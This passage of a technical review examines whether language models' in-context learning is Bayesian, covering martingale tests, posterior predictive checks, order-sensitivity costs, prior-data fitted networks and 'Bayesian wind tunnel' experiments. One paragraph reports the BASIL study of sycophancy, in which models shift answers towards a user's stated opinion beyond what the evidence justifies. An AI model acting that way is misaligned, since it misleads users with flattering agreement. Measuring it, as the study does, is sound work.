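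The models did worse on the other two kinds of data. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers that varied too little. Their variance was 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows that the true variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance of at least 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient records.

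Falck and colleagues also measured how uncertainty shrinks with data. They calculated the share of heads in each continuation, then the range that held the middle half of these shares. For a Bayesian with $n$ observations, the width of this range should fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many observations should halve it. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral came fairly close to this rate. The width fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations.

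An unusual prior is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's result. A Bayesian would need a prior concentrated near the true value to be so confident after a few tosses, and would then remain confident with more data. But GPT-3.5's range was too wide after many observations.

### What a failed test rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference about a coin, a normal distribution or a disease rate in the models they tested, but are weaker evidence against the claim that a model's next prediction is approximately Bayesian.

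Small errors can accumulate over a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues make this argument, which is why they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The short coin continuations are consistent with approximate output match. Accumulated error is a weaker explanation for the results on normally distributed data, because most models failed there over only 50 generated numbers.

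The failures also don't refute the population account. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on web text is Bayesian about web text, where order usually matters. For example, people who make up a "random" list of heads and tails tend to alternate too often. A perfect predictor of text would allow for a person having invented the list, even if the prompt describes the tosses as independent. It could therefore fail the test and still match its training distribution exactly. Order also matters in Xie and colleagues' theory, whose exact predictor treats the prompt as text from a hidden Markov model. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this theory doesn't strictly match the hypothesis they test, though its assumptions make the predictor behave similarly to one that treats the examples as independent.

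If this explanation is correct, training on suitable data should help. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 coin-flip sequences with biases drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The fine-tuned model followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some checks.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models with instruction tuning (training to follow requests), generally performed worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may have made them less Bayesian. The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 offers some support for this, but the two may differ in other ways too.

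### A coherent model can still be the wrong model

In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) instead assume that a model's predictions are exchangeable, or close to it, and ask whether the Bayesian model that these predictions imply suits the task.

Their method needs some examples for the prompt and some held-out examples from the same task. The language model first extends the prompt with examples of its own, which is meant to approximate drawing one value of the latent variable from the posterior. It then generates a further dataset from this longer prompt. The method compares the model's log loss on this dataset with its log loss on the held-out examples. Repeating this many times gives a p-value, the share of runs in which the loss on the generated dataset is at least as high as the loss on the held-out examples. A low p-value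 suggests that the model doesn't fit the task.

Jesson and colleagues prove that with infinitely long extensions this equals the p-value from a standard Bayesian check, which requires direct access to the posterior. In practice the extensions are finite, and Jesson and colleagues leave the size of the resulting error to future work. In a polynomial regression task where the exact posterior was available, the p-values got closer to the correct ones as the number of generated examples rose from 2 to 100.

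For language, they tested Llama 2 7B on two tasks it could do and two where it barely beat guessing. The first two were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories. The other two were deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt and 10 generated ones, the p-value distinguished the two groups of tasks better than chance at every significance level they tried. They also report results for Gemma 2 9B.

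This doesn't contradict the results of Falck and colleagues, because coherence and fit are separate properties. A Bayesian who is certain that a coin lands heads 80% of the time makes exchangeable predictions even if the coin actually lands heads 20% of the time. But this predictor's log loss averages about 1.92 bits per toss on real tosses, compared with 0.72 on tosses it generates, so its p-value is close to zero. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of exactly 1 bit on every toss, whether real or generated, so its p-value is 1 even if the coin always lands heads.

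The method also depends on the property that Falck and colleagues tested. If a model's continuations drift, the extended prompt is no longer a draw from the posterior, and the proof doesn't apply. The p-value might still be a useful warning, and the experiments assess it as one.

### What does a dependence on order cost?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers aren't exactly exchangeable, but argue that a predictor's score depends on the probabilities it gives to what happens, not on whether those probabilities would change if the data came in another order. They propose measuring a violation of exchangeability by the log loss it adds.

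The total log loss over a sequence is also called the code length, because a predictor can be used to compress data, and its log loss in bits is the length of the compressed file. Write $L$ for the code length, $b_t$ for the Bayesian's prediction at step $t$ and $q_t$ for the model's. When the data come from the Bayesian's source, the expected excess is again the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step:

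$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(q) - L(b)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_t, q_t)\big]$$

where the first argument is the correct distribution. If the data come from some other source $P$, the expected excess is instead the model's divergence from $P$ minus the Bayesian's divergence from $P$. That difference can be negative, because a model can beat a Bayesian who has the wrong prior.

The second result concerns one set of observations in different orders. Let $q^g$ be the model's prediction when the observations are in order $g$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these predictions over orders. The correct prediction $b$ is the same for every order. Adding and subtracting $\log \bar q$ gives

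$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b, q^g)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b, \bar q) + \underbrace{\sum_x b(x)\Big(\log \bar q(x) - \mathbb{E}_g\big[\log q^g(x)\big]\Big)}_{\text{cost of order}}$$

The cost of order can't be negative, since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

In the earlier example, where the correct probability is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the order, each answer has an expected extra loss of

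$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.4} = -0.132 + 0.161 = 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

All of this loss comes from order. Other pairs of predictions divide the loss differently.

| Predictions in the two orders | Average prediction | Extra loss from using one order | Extra loss from using the average | Cost of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.029 bits | 0 | 0.029 bits |
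| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.078 bits | 0.068 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.126 bits | 0.126 bits | 0 |

Averaging removes only the errors that vary with order. The predictions in the last row are the worst of the three, but their errors don't vary with order, so averaging removes none of them.

The decomposition applies only when order is irrelevant to the task, as with coin tosses or a set of retrieved documents, but not the steps of a proof. In one of Chlon and colleagues' tasks, the first example has a special meaning, so reordering the examples changes the right answer. They don't count such order effects as errors.

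On questions with several pieces of evidence in the prompt, sensitivity to the order of the evidence added 0.15 bits per token to Qwen2.5-7B's log loss but only 0.014 to Llama 3.1 8B's. Removing this extra loss doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. On multiple-choice questions adapted from a set of school mathematics problems, averaging predictions over eight orders reduced log loss by about 3%, while accuracy stayed at about 43%.

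### How close Qwen2.5 comes to a Bayesian

Chlon and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B with exact Bayesian predictions. The prompt was a list of zeros and ones in one task and a list of symbols with four possible values in another. The Bayesian's prior gave slightly more weight to extreme biases than a uniform prior does, so after $h$ ones in $n$ observations, the Bayesian predicts that the next is a one with probability $(h + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$.

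After 256 observations, the average divergence for zeros and ones was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. For four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models put more than 99.9% of their probability on the permitted symbols, so the comparison ignores very little of it. The divergences are for single orderings of the observations, but Chlon and colleagues first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities so that no symbol's probability would be near zero. This adds at most 0.0145 bits to the divergence.

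These numbers are small, but they are over a thousand times the average divergence of Feder and Urbanke's coin network, which was trained on the same source it was tested on. Some individual errors were also large. On zeros and ones, the smaller model's probabilities were off by 0.04 on average, but by 0.24 on the worst of the 256 contexts. The larger model's worst error was 0.23.

A long list of symbols is also a poor test of whether a model is Bayesian, because a Bayesian and a simple counter make almost the same predictions. After 192 ones and 64 zeros, the probability that the next symbol is a one is 0.750 by simple counting and 0.749 for the Bayesian. The divergence between these predictions is less than 0.000004 bits, thousands of times smaller than either model's error. A close match at this length shows only that the model has learned the frequencies.

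Regression makes the comparison harder. The prompt listed pairs of digits from a noisy straight line, with no instructions, and the model had to predict the second digit of the last pair. A second version had two input digits for each output. The table gives the average divergence of the model's distribution over digits from the Bayesian's.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
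|---|---|---|---|
| one input | 25 | 0.388 bits | 0.309 bits |
| one input | 50 | 0.238 bits | 0.251 bits |
| one input | 100 | 0.131 bits | 0.160 bits |
| two inputs | 25 | 0.669 bits | 0.761 bits |
| two inputs | 50 | 0.439 bits | 0.456 bits |
| two inputs | 100 | 0.318 bits | 0.325 bits |

Both models' predictions came closer to the Bayesian's as the number of examples rose, but the larger model's were further away in five of the six rows. The models matched the Bayesian's mean much better than the rest of its distribution. With one input and 100 examples, the smaller model's mean correlated at 0.988 with the Bayesian's, but the two agreed on the most likely digit only 68% of the time.

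With two inputs and 25 examples, the smaller model's mean correlated slightly better with the mean of a simplified Bayesian that left out part of the input (0.891) than with that of the full Bayesian (0.880). By 100 examples, the full Bayesian was clearly the better match (0.965 compared with 0.881). Comparing the Bayesian explanation with an alternative is more informative than a high correlation by itself.

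Chlon and colleagues make a similar comparison for the lists of symbols, using "plug-in" predictors as the alternatives. These estimate the frequencies and then predict as if the estimate were exact. One uses the raw frequency, and another adds one to each count first. The model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian's than to plug-in predictions, especially with few observations. After a single observation, the raw frequency gives a probability of 1 to the symbol just seen and 0 to every other symbol. Qwen2.5 assigned a total probability of up to 0.68 to symbols it hadn't seen.

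This is good evidence against the raw frequency as the model's rule, at least for short lists. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference, because many rules avoid giving zero to unseen symbols. One is the other plug-in predictor, which adds one to each count. That rule is exactly the posterior predictive for a uniform prior, so comparing the model with it compares two priors. The plug-in comparison also averages the model's predictions over orderings, so it concerns the pooled answer from several forward passes.

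### Where the dependence on order comes from

Most transformers represent the order of their input with a position encoding, which adds information about each token's place. To test its effect, Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on sequences of coin tosses. One had no position encoding, and the others used four common kinds. They then reshuffled sequences of 20 and 40 tosses 500 times each and measured how much the prediction varied with the order. They attribute this sensitivity to the position encoding.

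The network without an encoding combines information from the tosses in a way that can't depend on their order. The experiment shows that a position encoding is enough to make a network sensitive to order, even when order is irrelevant to predicting the data. It doesn't show that the encoding is the only cause of this sensitivity in language models. In most of them, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the input affects the computation even without an encoding.

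Chlon and colleagues also changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B receives, without retraining it, to separate the effect of position from the effect of the examples. In another experiment they altered the model's internal activations, but that experiment is evidence about what the model computes internally rather than about how its predictions fit together.

### From the first version to the later one

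In the version released in July 2025, Chlon and colleagues make stronger claims based on different evidence. They argue that position encodings cause violations of the martingale property, and that these violations shrink in proportion to $\log n / n$ as the context length $n$ grows. To test this, they ran GPT-3 on sequences with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and measured how much one additional symbol changes the log probability of the symbol after it.

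An exact Bayesian's predictions also change with each observation, so that quantity doesn't measure violations of the martingale property. After four heads and four tails, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5. Another head would raise this to 0.545, and another tail would lower it to 0.455. The average is still 0.5, as the martingale property requires. But the July version averages the absolute sizes of the changes, which can't cancel, so even this Bayesian would appear to have a gap that shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Only the difference between the two curves could be evidence of a violation. The data did favour $\log n/n$, but connecting that shape to the position encoding would require a specific model of the errors.

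The details of that model are also doubtful. The July version attributes a pattern that repeats every 64 tokens to GPT-3's "rotary" position encoding, but OpenAI's published description of GPT-3 is older than that technique.

The July version also reports that averaging predictions over $k$ orders reduced their variation by a factor of about $k^{0.48}$, close to the predicted $\sqrt{k}$. Averaging any $k$ independent random numbers has this effect, so the result shows that averaging makes predictions more stable but doesn't show that it makes them Bayesian.

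The later version no longer relies on the scaling law. It keeps a short calculation of how a position encoding could produce sensitivity to order, but notes that its main theorems don't depend on this calculation. Those theorems hold for any predictor, and replace a claim about how transformers work with a way to measure the loss their violations cause. The July version describes transformers as carrying out approximate Bayesian inference through attention, whereas the later one states that its experiments are not evidence that transformers are "literal posterior samplers".

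### How much of the forward-pass claim survives

The reply succeeds against one inference, that a model predicts poorly if it violates exchangeability. Such a model can still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. Falck and colleagues' results for short sequences of coin tosses are consistent with this.

Chlon and colleagues also prove that a low loss limits how much order can affect the model's predictions. For two randomly chosen orders, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities for any event is at most twice the average divergence from the Bayesian, measured in nats. An average divergence of 0.020 bits limits the typical difference to about 0.17. Output match would require no difference at all, so the result supports only an approximate version of the claim, and only on average over the contexts and orders tested.

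A good average over orders gives less support still, because it describes the pooled answer from several runs and not any single forward pass.

Even when predictions are averaged over all orders of the context, they need not match those of a Bayesian who treats the tosses as exchangeable. The earlier example model gives heads a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. A context with one toss has only one order, so averaging changes nothing. Yet head-tail and tail-head still have different probabilities, and after the model generates one toss, its average prediction of heads for the next rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Exchangeability therefore also requires predictions for contexts with different contents to fit together, which the martingale test checks. The rising share of ones in Llama 2's and Mistral's continuations violates this second requirement, and a measure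 of order sensitivity alone could miss it.

### Probabilities in tokens and probabilities in words

All of these tests use next-token probabilities or samples from them. A language model can also write a probability as text, for example "I'm 70% sure", and this number can differ from its next-token probability. A model might give the token "heads" a probability of 0.55 but write "70%" when asked for the chance of heads. The written number is itself sampled from a distribution over tokens, so a second request might produce "60%".

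Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, studied the first kind. They found that language models often start with a biased prior about a coin, and that describing the coin's bias in the prompt affects the models less than showing them example tosses. Given enough tosses, the models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the priors rather than to the updating.

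We cannot tell a bad prior from bad updating using a model's first prediction alone, because that prediction gives only the prior's average. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 before any tosses. After ten tails in a row, a Bayesian with a weak prior, equivalent to having seen 7 heads and 3 tails, would lower this to 0.35. One with a strong prior, equivalent to 70 heads and 30 tails, would lower it only to 0.64. Either response could therefore be explained by the prior, unless the same prior also has to account for the model's predictions in other contexts.

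For probabilities in words, a researcher can ask for each part of Bayes' rule separately. Suppose a model states that a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and that a piece of evidence would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Its probability after seeing the evidence should then be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63$$

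If it states 80% instead, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the truth of the claim.

Atwell and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayesian consistency to study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. A model that changes its answer after a user gives an opinion isn't always being sycophantic, since the opinion may be evidence. *BASIL* therefore tries to separate the shift that the information justifies from the shift towards agreement. It finds sycophantic shifts in several models, but these don't always make the models less consistent with Bayes' rule. In the example above, a model that responds too weakly to evidence might state 50% instead of 63%. If a user's approval then pushes it to 60%, its answer is closer to the Bayesian one, but for a bad reason.

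## Can a trained network match a known posterior on individual contexts?

Researchers who design the source of the training data know its prior, and for many sources they can compute the exact posterior predictive on any context. They can then train a network on that source and compare its output with the exact answer on each new context. This tests output match directly, which nobody can do for a language model trained on web text. The two-coin network in Feder and Urbanke's experiments came very close to the exact answer, but that answer depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Other researchers have tried the same comparison on harder sources.

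### Prior-data fitted networks

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, transformers that take a whole dataset as their context. At each training step, a program draws a task from the prior, draws a dataset from the task and hides some of the labels. The network learns to predict the hidden labels from the remaining examples by minimising log loss. After training, a user can supply a real dataset and a new case, and one forward pass returns a distribution for the missing label. If the label is a number, the network divides the number line into buckets that are equally probable under the prior and gives a probability for each.

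The first test used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, so the posterior predictive has a formula. For example, suppose the values at two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8. If the first value is 1, the second has a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. A network that has learned this Gaussian process should return that normal distribution, divided into buckets.

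Müller and colleagues plotted the network's mean and confidence bounds next to the exact ones for a context of two examples. The curves were so close that the plot uses arrows to mark the visible differences. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, the network's log loss was close to that of the exact predictor, and the gap shrank as the number of training datasets grew. Since the excess log loss is the average KL divergence, this shows that the network closely matches the exact predictor on average over datasets from the prior.

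They then made the problem harder by putting a prior on the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how smooth its functions are, instead of fixing them. The posterior predictive no longer has a formula, so the lowest possible loss is unknown. That minimum is the same for every method, however, so the difference between two methods' losses is still the difference between their average divergences from the posterior predictive. The network had a lower loss than both of the usual approximations, one that picks the single best settings for each dataset and a sampling method called NUTS that draws many settings from the posterior. The network was therefore the closest of the three on average, although how close it was can't be determined from the loss. It was also over 200 times faster than the first method and at least 1,000 times faster than NUTS, not counting training time.

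The paper also proves a slightly stronger form of the theorem about expected loss. If the network can represent the posterior predictive, then at the minimum of the loss its output equals the posterior predictive for every dataset on which that is defined. When data are continuous, each particular dataset has probability zero, so the loss can't rule out errors on isolated datasets without a further assumption such as continuity.

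A real network may still miss the minimum because of its architecture, finite training data or imperfect optimisation, as *TabCUQ* (2026) notes for prior-data fitted networks. The network that made the same prediction after one head as after ten missed it because of its architecture. A test on Gaussian processes wouldn't reveal this fault, because inputs drawn at random from a continuous range are never identical.

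### Samples from the posterior itself

A prior-data fitted network returns a distribution for one label. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to produce the posterior over the latent variables, such as all the coefficients of a regression. Each training example paired a dataset with the latent values that had generated it. One part of the network encodes the dataset. The other takes a random draw from a normal distribution and changes it in small steps into a sample from the approximate posterior. This second part runs repeatedly for every sample, so producing a sample takes more than one forward pass.

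For each test dataset, Reuter and colleagues compared 1,000 of these samples with samples from the exact posterior where a formula exists. Otherwise, they compared them with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method they treat as the gold standard. They made the same comparison for several variational methods, which search a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

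Their strictest measure trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. The score is the chance that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair made up of one sample from each set. It is 0.5 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. The table gives averages over 50 synthetic datasets and 17 real ones.

| Statistical model | Data | Transformer | Best variational method |
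|---|---|---|---|
| generalised linear models | synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| generalised linear models | real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| factor analysis | synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| factor analysis | real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Gaussian mixtures | real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The transformer was closer to the reference in every row. But a score of 0.825 means that the classifier could usually tell the transformer's samples from the reference samples, so only factor analysis on synthetic data comes near a true match. The other two measures mostly give the same result as the classifier. The exception is on real data, where a variational method did better than the transformer on Wasserstein distance (roughly how far one set of samples must move to become the other) for generalised linear models and factor analysis. Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical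 problems in the factor analysis result.

The real datasets also test the transformer on data that may not look like a typical draw from the training prior, though the posterior under the assumed model is still well defined. The transformer did no worse on them for generalised linear models but clearly worse for factor analysis. When Reuter and colleagues widened the gap between training and test data, the match to the posterior got steadily worse. They also found that the transformer was only about as good as the variational methods with 20 or 50 latent variables, though they note that their measures become less sensitive in high dimensions.

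*In-Context Parametric Inference* (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) found a larger shortfall in linear regression with 100 inputs. They scored each method by the squared error of its predictions on new points. The exact posterior had an error of 14.5, as did a sampling method that ran several chains on each dataset. Nine kinds of transformer-based posterior estimator had errors between 22.9 and 32.7, and a transformer that output a single best guess at the regression weights had an error of 28.1. Some of the nine could represent distributions far more complicated than the correct normal posterior, so those estimators' errors must come mainly from what the networks learned.

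### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues make the strongest claims of a match, describing their results as the "first empirical proof" that neural sequence models can realise exact Bayesian posteriors. They call their tasks Bayesian wind tunnels because, as in a wind tunnel, the test conditions are fully known. Each task has an exact posterior and far too many possible latent variables for a network to memorise.

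One task is to infer a hidden one-to-one matching, or bijection, between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible matchings, and each training batch used new ones, at most 9.6 million in all. The network had six layers and 2.67 million weights. On 2,000 held-out matchings, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits.

The second task uses a hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. To see what the exact predictor does, suppose someone tosses the coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and before each new toss swaps one coin for the other with probability 0.1. After a head, the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.8. Before the next toss the coins may be swapped, which brings it to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the probability of another head is 0.644. If a tail follows, Bayes' rule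 gives

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.2}{0.74 \times 0.2 + 0.26 \times 0.8} = 0.42$$

Without swaps it would be 0.5. After a tail and then a head it would be 0.58, so order now matters. In general, if $b_t(j)$ is the posterior probability of state $j$ after $t$ symbols and $x_t$ is the latest symbol, then

$$b_t(j) \;\propto\; E_j(x_t) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}$$

where the table $T$ gives the probability of moving from each state $i$ to each state $j$, and the table $E$ gives the probability of each symbol in each state. This recursion is called the forward algorithm. Each sequence has newly drawn $T$ and $E$, which the network receives at the start. (The paper describes the network's target in one place as the next symbol and in another as the hidden state.)

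On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the average entropy error was 0.000075 bits. Results were similar for five networks trained from different random seeds.

### How exact is the match?

The network's average error of 0.003 bits is thousands of times larger than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as smaller. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding would change an entropy of 4 bits by less than a millionth of a bit. The match is close but not exact, as one would expect from a network trained for a finite time.

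As with the coins, the entropy could also be right and the distribution wrong. With ten candidates left, a network that divided its probability evenly among the ten outputs already used would have the correct entropy. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the tasks strongly limit which distributions have a given entropy. For the bijections, this is true once we know that the network gives no probability to used outputs. If $m$ outputs remain and $q$ is the network's distribution over them, then

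$$\log_2 m - \text{entropy of } q = \sum_y q(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{1/m}$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the uniform one, so it is zero only if the two are the same. For the hidden Markov model, however, the network can have the correct entropy but the wrong distribution. If the correct probabilities of the five symbols are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, any reordering of these numbers has the same entropy.

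They therefore also compared the full distributions, using the KL divergence and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

| Predictions | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| bijection, new inputs | 0.00082 nats | 0.027 |
| bijection, repeated inputs | below 0.000001 nats | below 0.0001 |
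| hidden Markov model, 20 symbols | 0.00011 nats | 0.018 |

This check rules out the worst possibilities. The network can't be spreading its probability over the wrong outputs, because the distance would then be close to 1. If ten outputs remain, a distance of 0.027 could mean that five of them get a probability of about 0.105 and the other five about 0.095. (The row for repeated inputs is odd, since the paper elsewhere states that inputs never repeat within a sequence. A repeated input only requires the network to copy the answer, so the first row is the relevant one.)

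The table's divergences and distances are inconsistent, however. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.00082 nats limits the average distance to 0.020, and 0.00011 nats limits it to 0.007, but the distances in the table are larger. Either some of the figures are wrong, or the two columns cover different predictions or use the terms in an unusual way. The divergence as the paper writes it is also infinite if the network gives any probability to an output that Bayes' rule excludes. A standard output layer gives every output some probability, so the calculation must have reversed the two distributions or smoothed them.

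If the distances are correct, the divergences must be at least 0.0021 bits for new inputs and 0.0009 bits for the hidden Markov model. Those are still good matches, but the entropy error of 0.000075 bits makes them look closer than they are. For a single coin, changing the probability of heads from 0.68 to 0.698, an error of 0.018, changes the entropy by 0.02 bits.

All of these figures are averages over held-out sequences from the training distribution. An average distance of 0.027 would allow up to 5% of contexts to have a distance of 0.5 or more. Agarwal and colleagues also checked positions separately, which makes a large error at one particular length unlikely. For each task, they plotted the entropy for eight individual sequences, all of which followed the exact curve. But if a network failed on one sequence in ten, eight random sequences would still all look fine 43% of the time. They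 don't report the worst context out of the 2,000 sequences, which would be the most direct evidence about individual contexts. Chlon and colleagues did report worst cases for Qwen2.5-7B on lists of zeros and ones, and the largest error was six times the average.

### Longer sequences and relabelled states

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the hidden Markov network on sequences longer than those in training. The average entropy error rose from 0.000075 bits at length 20 to 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.029 bits at length 50. They describe the increase as smooth, with no jump at the 20th symbol, and take it as strong evidence that the network learned a general procedure.

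The averages suggest a sharper change. If the first 20 predictions are as accurate in a long sequence as in a short one, they contribute almost nothing to the average error at length 30. The next ten predictions must then have an average error of about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times that of the first 20. This would require the error to rise quickly, though not necessarily in a jump.

An error of 0.037 bits is still small for sequences longer than any in training. The architecture learns a separate vector for each position, and positions after the 20th never appeared in training. A multilayer perceptron had an error of about 0.4 bits at every length. So the network did more than store answers for short sequences, but it matches the posterior closely only at the length it was trained on. A close match at length 20 doesn't guarantee a small error on longer sequences, since a variant without attention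 in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at length 20 and 1.79 bits at length 50.

In another test, they renamed the hidden states and rearranged $T$ and $E$ to match. The exact predictions stay the same, and the network's entropy error hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the training distribution treats all five states alike. A renamed model is as probable in training as the original, so on average the network should do equally well on both, whatever it has learned.

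### What the tasks require a network to infer

The bijection task tests Bayesian inference over $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ matchings. Because all matchings are equally likely at the start, the much simpler rule of spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs gives exactly the same predictions as Bayes' rule.

A network following this rule only has to track which of the 20 outputs have appeared. It doesn't need to evaluate complete matchings or balance pieces of evidence against each other, because each pair either rules out a matching or leaves it as probable as every other remaining one. There are too many matchings for the network to have memorised them, but it could still be using this rule. There are only about a million possible sets of used outputs, and marking outputs off one by one doesn't require storing a table of those sets.

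A different prior would separate the two. Suppose half the sequences use a random matching, and the other half pair each number with the next one up (and 20 with 1). The first pair revealed is 3 with 4. A random matching would produce this pair only one time in 20, so the posterior for the regular matching is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.952$$

If the next input is 7, Bayes' rule gives the output 8 a probability of 0.955, while the unused-outputs rule gives it 1/19, or 0.053. A network trained on this source that predicted 0.955 would have learned something about weighing hypotheses that we couldn't detect with the original task.

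The hidden Markov task does require a network to weigh evidence. A symbol usually makes some states more probable without ruling out the rest, so a rule as simple as marking off outputs would not give the right answer. But the network receives $T$ and $E$, so it has to infer only which of the five states the process is in. If it also had to learn $T$ and $E$ from the symbols, there would be 40 unknown probabilities, and the posterior would have no simple formula. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their result as exact inference for "filtering and elimination, not general Bayesian model selection."

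Their regression task does have unknown parameters. Each sequence contains six noisy examples of a linear function with three weights, and the network predicts the label of a new input as probabilities over 41 intervals. The posterior is normal and easy to compute. A transformer with 857,000 parameters had an average divergence of 0.034 nats (0.049 bits) from the exact prediction, compared with 0.22 nats for a multilayer perceptron of the same size. By Pinsker's inequality, the transformer's divergence allows an average error of up to 0.13 in a probability. The transformer's prediction is a decent approximation but not exact, and its divergence is about 40 times that reported for the bijections. The model sizes and training runs differ between the two tasks, so the gap may not be due to the function's unknown weights.

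### Comparing architectures

The same tasks show how much the match depends on the network. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM and Mamba for comparison. Like an LSTM, Mamba reads a sequence one step at a time, and it lets each input control what its memory keeps.

| Architecture | Entropy error, bijections | Entropy error, hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits |
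| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits |
| multilayer perceptron | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits |

The transformer's error of 0.049 bits is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits given for the same task. The paper explains that the smaller error comes from a network designed for this task, and the larger one from a network chosen to allow a fair comparison. The two networks are almost the same size, with 2.68 million and 2.7 million weights. The smaller error therefore describes one well-tuned design, and another transformer of nearly the same size, trained on the same source, can be much further from the posterior.

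Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing inference into three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating a belief about something that changes, and looking up an earlier item by its content. They conclude that transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two and part of the third, and LSTMs have only the first. The LSTM's success on bijections fits the unused-outputs rule well, because a small fixed memory can record which outputs have appeared.

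The LSTM's failure on the hidden Markov model is harder to interpret, because a network with a memory could in principle run the forward algorithm, which needs only the previous posterior, the new symbol and the two tables. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusions are about what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better starting weights or a wider search over training settings might narrow the gaps. The results are therefore only weak evidence about what each architecture could learn.

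### Many predictions in a row

The comparisons so far use one prediction per context, but two different posteriors can give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression with two weights. After one observation, with inputs 1 and 1 and output 1, two different priors both lead to a posterior mean of 0.5 for each weight. The mean prediction for a new input of 1 and −1 is therefore 0 under both priors. One predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two, but comparing their means, as many regression experiments do, would not reveal the difference.

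Their method of generating long continuations and inferring the posterior they imply can reveal such differences. They applied it to networks trained on urn, regression and Markov chain tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, the implied posterior went from covering only those tasks to covering the full task distribution, the same change Raventós and colleagues had found by comparing predictions.

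Researchers can also sample continuations from networks whose exact posterior nobody can compute. TabPFN is a widely used prior-data fitted network for tabular data, trained on synthetic tables from a very broad prior. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) tested whether it satisfies the martingale property, meaning that adding generated data leaves the forecast unchanged on average. They gave it 25 numbers from a skewed (gamma) distribution, sampled the next number from its prediction, added it to the data and repeated this for up to 1,000 steps.

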